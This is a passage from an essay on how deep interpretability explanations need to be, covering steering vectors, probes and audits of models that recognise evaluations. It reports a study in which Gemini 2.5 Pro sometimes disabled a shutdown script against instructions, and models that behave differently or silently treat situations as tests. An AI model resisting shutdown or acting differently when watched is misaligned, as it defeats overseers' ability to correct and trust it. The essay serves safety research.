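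The comparison also makes prompting look more useful for audits than it is. Donnelly and colleagues had trained their model on documents about evaluations, so it was likely to respond to statements about whether it was being tested. A model that already classifies its situation as a likely test could treat an assurance that everything is real as further evidence of one. A steering vector avoids this problem because it adds no text.

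The vector in the table came from Tim Hua and colleagues, who had used it on a model they trained to add type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, only during evaluations. Steering that model towards deployment reduced the hints. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes the project alongside Anthropic's audit. Hua and colleagues already knew how their model responded to tests, but nobody knew in advance how Claude Sonnet 4.5 would behave if it took the scenarios to be real.

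A vector that changes a behaviour can still be useless for detecting it, just as aspirin relieves headaches but measuring aspirin in people's blood doesn't reveal who has one. Donnelly and colleagues measured activations along Hua's direction just before the model began to reason, and tried to predict which answers would contain the symbol. They scored the predictions by the chance that a random answer with the symbol ranks above a random one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. On users' conversations, Hua's direction scored 0.48, although adding or subtracting it greatly changed how often the symbol appeared. Typical scores for more elaborate methods were between 0.63 and 0.72 across four sets of prompts, but some were near chance.

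### The practical programme

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, which had spent years trying to reverse-engineer networks, modelled its own work on the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nanda, Engels and colleagues recommend that researchers name a long-term goal and then choose a proxy task that they can measure on today's models, where success would be real evidence of progress towards that goal. Suppressing evaluation awareness is one such task. Researchers should then try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, steering and probes, and develop more complicated ones only if these fail.

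This advice came partly from the team's experience with sparse autoencoders. In 2024 the team had judged them mainly by how accurately they reconstructed activations from a few features, and in hindsight could not tell how much a better score mattered. Practical tasks were more informative. The researchers had expected a probe built from a few interpretable features to work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but it mostly did not. Features also worked poorly for removing knowledge from a model, though they helped researchers find things they had not thought to look for, such as a model's representation of whether it knows facts about a particular person.

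The failure on unfamiliar data also matters for depth, because mechanistic explanations are supposed to hold under more changes by describing the parts that stay the same. If a probe made of labelled parts fails as soon as the data changes, its labels may be understandable without referring to parts that stay the same.

*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), in a summary of a talk, cites the audit as a case where simple steering was more effective than complex methods. The system card supports the weaker claim that sparse-autoencoder features, which took far more work to obtain, were neither clearly better nor clearly worse than vectors made from pairs of prompts. In Anthropic's automated audits, which use longer conversations, two vectors stood out because subtracting them increased several kinds of concerning behaviour. One came from a pair of prompts and the other was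 a sparse-autoencoder feature.

The DeepMind team's study of shutdown resistance used no information about the model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro was working through a list of maths problems on a computer, and the instructions said that the computer would shut down when the model asked for the next problem. The model could disable the shutdown script, and sometimes it did, occasionally even when the prompt explicitly asked it to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and found that it seemed confused by conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to let the computer shut down, although its behaviour could look like a drive for self-preservation. When they reworded the prompt to say that the shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied.

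Rewording the instructions tested the explanation by intervention, and the explanation passed. The result is strong evidence against a drive that overrides orders. However, a weak preference for staying on that gives way to an explicit command would have produced the same result, so the experiment does not rule out every worrying explanation. A developer who only wants the model to shut down on request may not need to know which explanation is right.

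The philosopher John Zerilli defends shallow explanations on more general grounds. In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* (2022), Zerilli considers the complaint that popular explanations of AI decisions are easy to understand but aren't backed by a fuller account that is faithful to the network's calculations. Zerilli thinks it is broadly right to put intelligibility ahead of completeness. In earlier work, Zerilli and colleagues pointed out that people accept a judge's reasons for a sentence without asking how the judge's brain works, and argued that demanding the equivalent from a machine would be a double standard.

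A causal handle seems to be enough explanation for someone who wants to contest a decision. If a bank's program refuses a loan because of the applicant's debts, the applicant can ask what would have happened with half the debt, and the bank can run the program again with that figure. The stated reason has to hold up under such tests, or it is only a plausible story. Comparing models with human judges is less convincing in new kinds of situation, because people have long experience of how other people behave in them and very little of how a new model does.

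Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved towards practical work. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to aim mainly at a full understanding of how models work, built up from interpretable components. It now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models, such as Claude Mythos 5.2, can solve more tasks without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they do write may catch fewer problems. Another is that models have caused real incidents, and people want to know why.

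Those two needs call for different depths. Translating activations into text may be enough to catch a problem. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method in which one copy of a model describes an activation in words and another copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description. The method revealed cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 treated a situation as a test without mentioning it. But training rewards the descriptions only for making accurate reconstruction possible, not for being true, so the researchers confirmed their findings with other methods. Lindsey reports that tools of this kind are becoming the basis of Anthropic's monitors but are not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence. Investigating why a model attacked a computer system requires more than an accurate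 description of its activations at the time.

### Failures that nobody notices

The main danger of relying on a handle is that it can stop working without any sign. Shone and Dunlap found an example in unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge. Developers usually check the result by asking the model about the subject, and its scores do fall. But most of the methods Shone and Dunlap tested on cybersecurity knowledge appeared to hide it instead of removing it. A developer who relied on the scores would think the knowledge was gone, while someone who found the right way to ask might still retrieve it. Examining individual neurons helped show what had happened.

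The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 could have a similar gap. Subtracting the vectors produced no misaligned actions in the financial-crimes test, which Anthropic takes as a good sign. But the result would look the same if a vector had stopped the model from mentioning tests without stopping it from recognising them. Anthropic suggests that some of its features may be connected more with talking about tests than with noticing them.

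Defenders of the practical approach can answer that deeper explanations also have gaps. Gurnee and colleagues' account of line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku leaves out several steps, and compact proofs work only for small networks. If no complete mechanism is available, a handle that researchers keep testing against new prompts and independent methods is better than nothing. This is a good reason to use handles, but the danger remains. Researchers can extend the range in which they know a handle works by testing it more, but to predict where it will stop working, they need to know what it depends on.

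Another objection, which the AI researcher Richard Ngo raised in a discussion of the DeepMind essay, is that researchers can't plan the most important discoveries by how useful they expect them to be. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would be good for, and might never have developed them if they had considered only projects likely to be useful within ten years. Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at DeepMind, replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. Nanda, Engels and colleagues accept that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but expect too many to do so anyway because they enjoy it. They advise those who do to check every couple of weeks whether they have learned anything they can test.

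The disagreement is partly about whether near-complete reverse-engineering is feasible. Nanda, Engels and colleagues consider it far out of reach, whereas Cammarata thinks neurons are already legible enough to make it realistic. If Cammarata is right, deeper explanations will become easier to get, and there will be less reason to settle for a causal handle.

### What the mechanism of aspirin added

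Bayer began to sell aspirin in 1899, more than seventy years before Vane found that it stops the production of prostaglandins. Doctors did not need to know this to treat a headache, because trials and experience had shown which kinds of pain the drug relieved and at what dose.

The mechanism did explain things that had seemed unconnected. Prostaglandins also protect the lining of the stomach, which is why aspirin can make it bleed. Platelets, the cell fragments that start a blood clot, use the same enzyme to produce a substance that makes them stick together. Aspirin disables the enzyme permanently, and platelets, which live about ten days, cannot replace it. A daily dose well below what a headache requires is therefore enough to help prevent clots. Doctors could also predict that a patient who stops taking aspirin the evening before an operation will still bleed more than usual.

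But doctors could use aspirin against clots before they knew how it worked. Lawrence Craven, a Californian doctor, noticed that patients who chewed aspirin gum after having their tonsils out bled more. In 1950 he reported giving aspirin to about 400 men, none of whom had a heart attack. The report had no control group and proposed no mechanism, and it attracted little attention.

Deeper knowledge also led to a serious mistake. In the early 1990s, biologists found that the enzyme has two forms, one of which protects the stomach while the other contributes more to inflammation. Drug companies developed painkillers that blocked mainly the second form, and these did cause fewer stomach ulcers. But the second form also helps make a substance that prevents clots. Merck withdrew one of the new drugs, Vioxx, in 2004 after a trial showed it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Researchers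 had used the mechanism to predict the effect on the stomach correctly, but only trials in patients established the danger to the heart.

For an AI model, as for a drug, the depth an explanation needs depends on what people want to use it for.

| Purpose | Depth required | What to check | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a behaviour or state | A reliable correlation, with no mechanism | Accuracy on new kinds of prompt and after each round of training | Flagging responses in which a model treats a situation as a test |
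| Correcting a behaviour | A causal handle that holds for the prompts and strengths in use | Cases where it pushes the wrong way, side effects, and whether the behaviour is gone or only hidden | Rewording the shutdown instruction |
| Finding a root cause | Enough of the mechanism, or of the training that produced it, to exclude rival explanations | Interventions for which the rivals predict different results | Whether noticing a test reminds a model of its principles or makes it aim to pass |
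| Giving assurance for untested situations | A mechanism that shows which conditions the behaviour depends on, and a limit on the effect of anything it leaves out | Predictions well outside the original tests, or a proof | Compact proofs, so far only for small networks |
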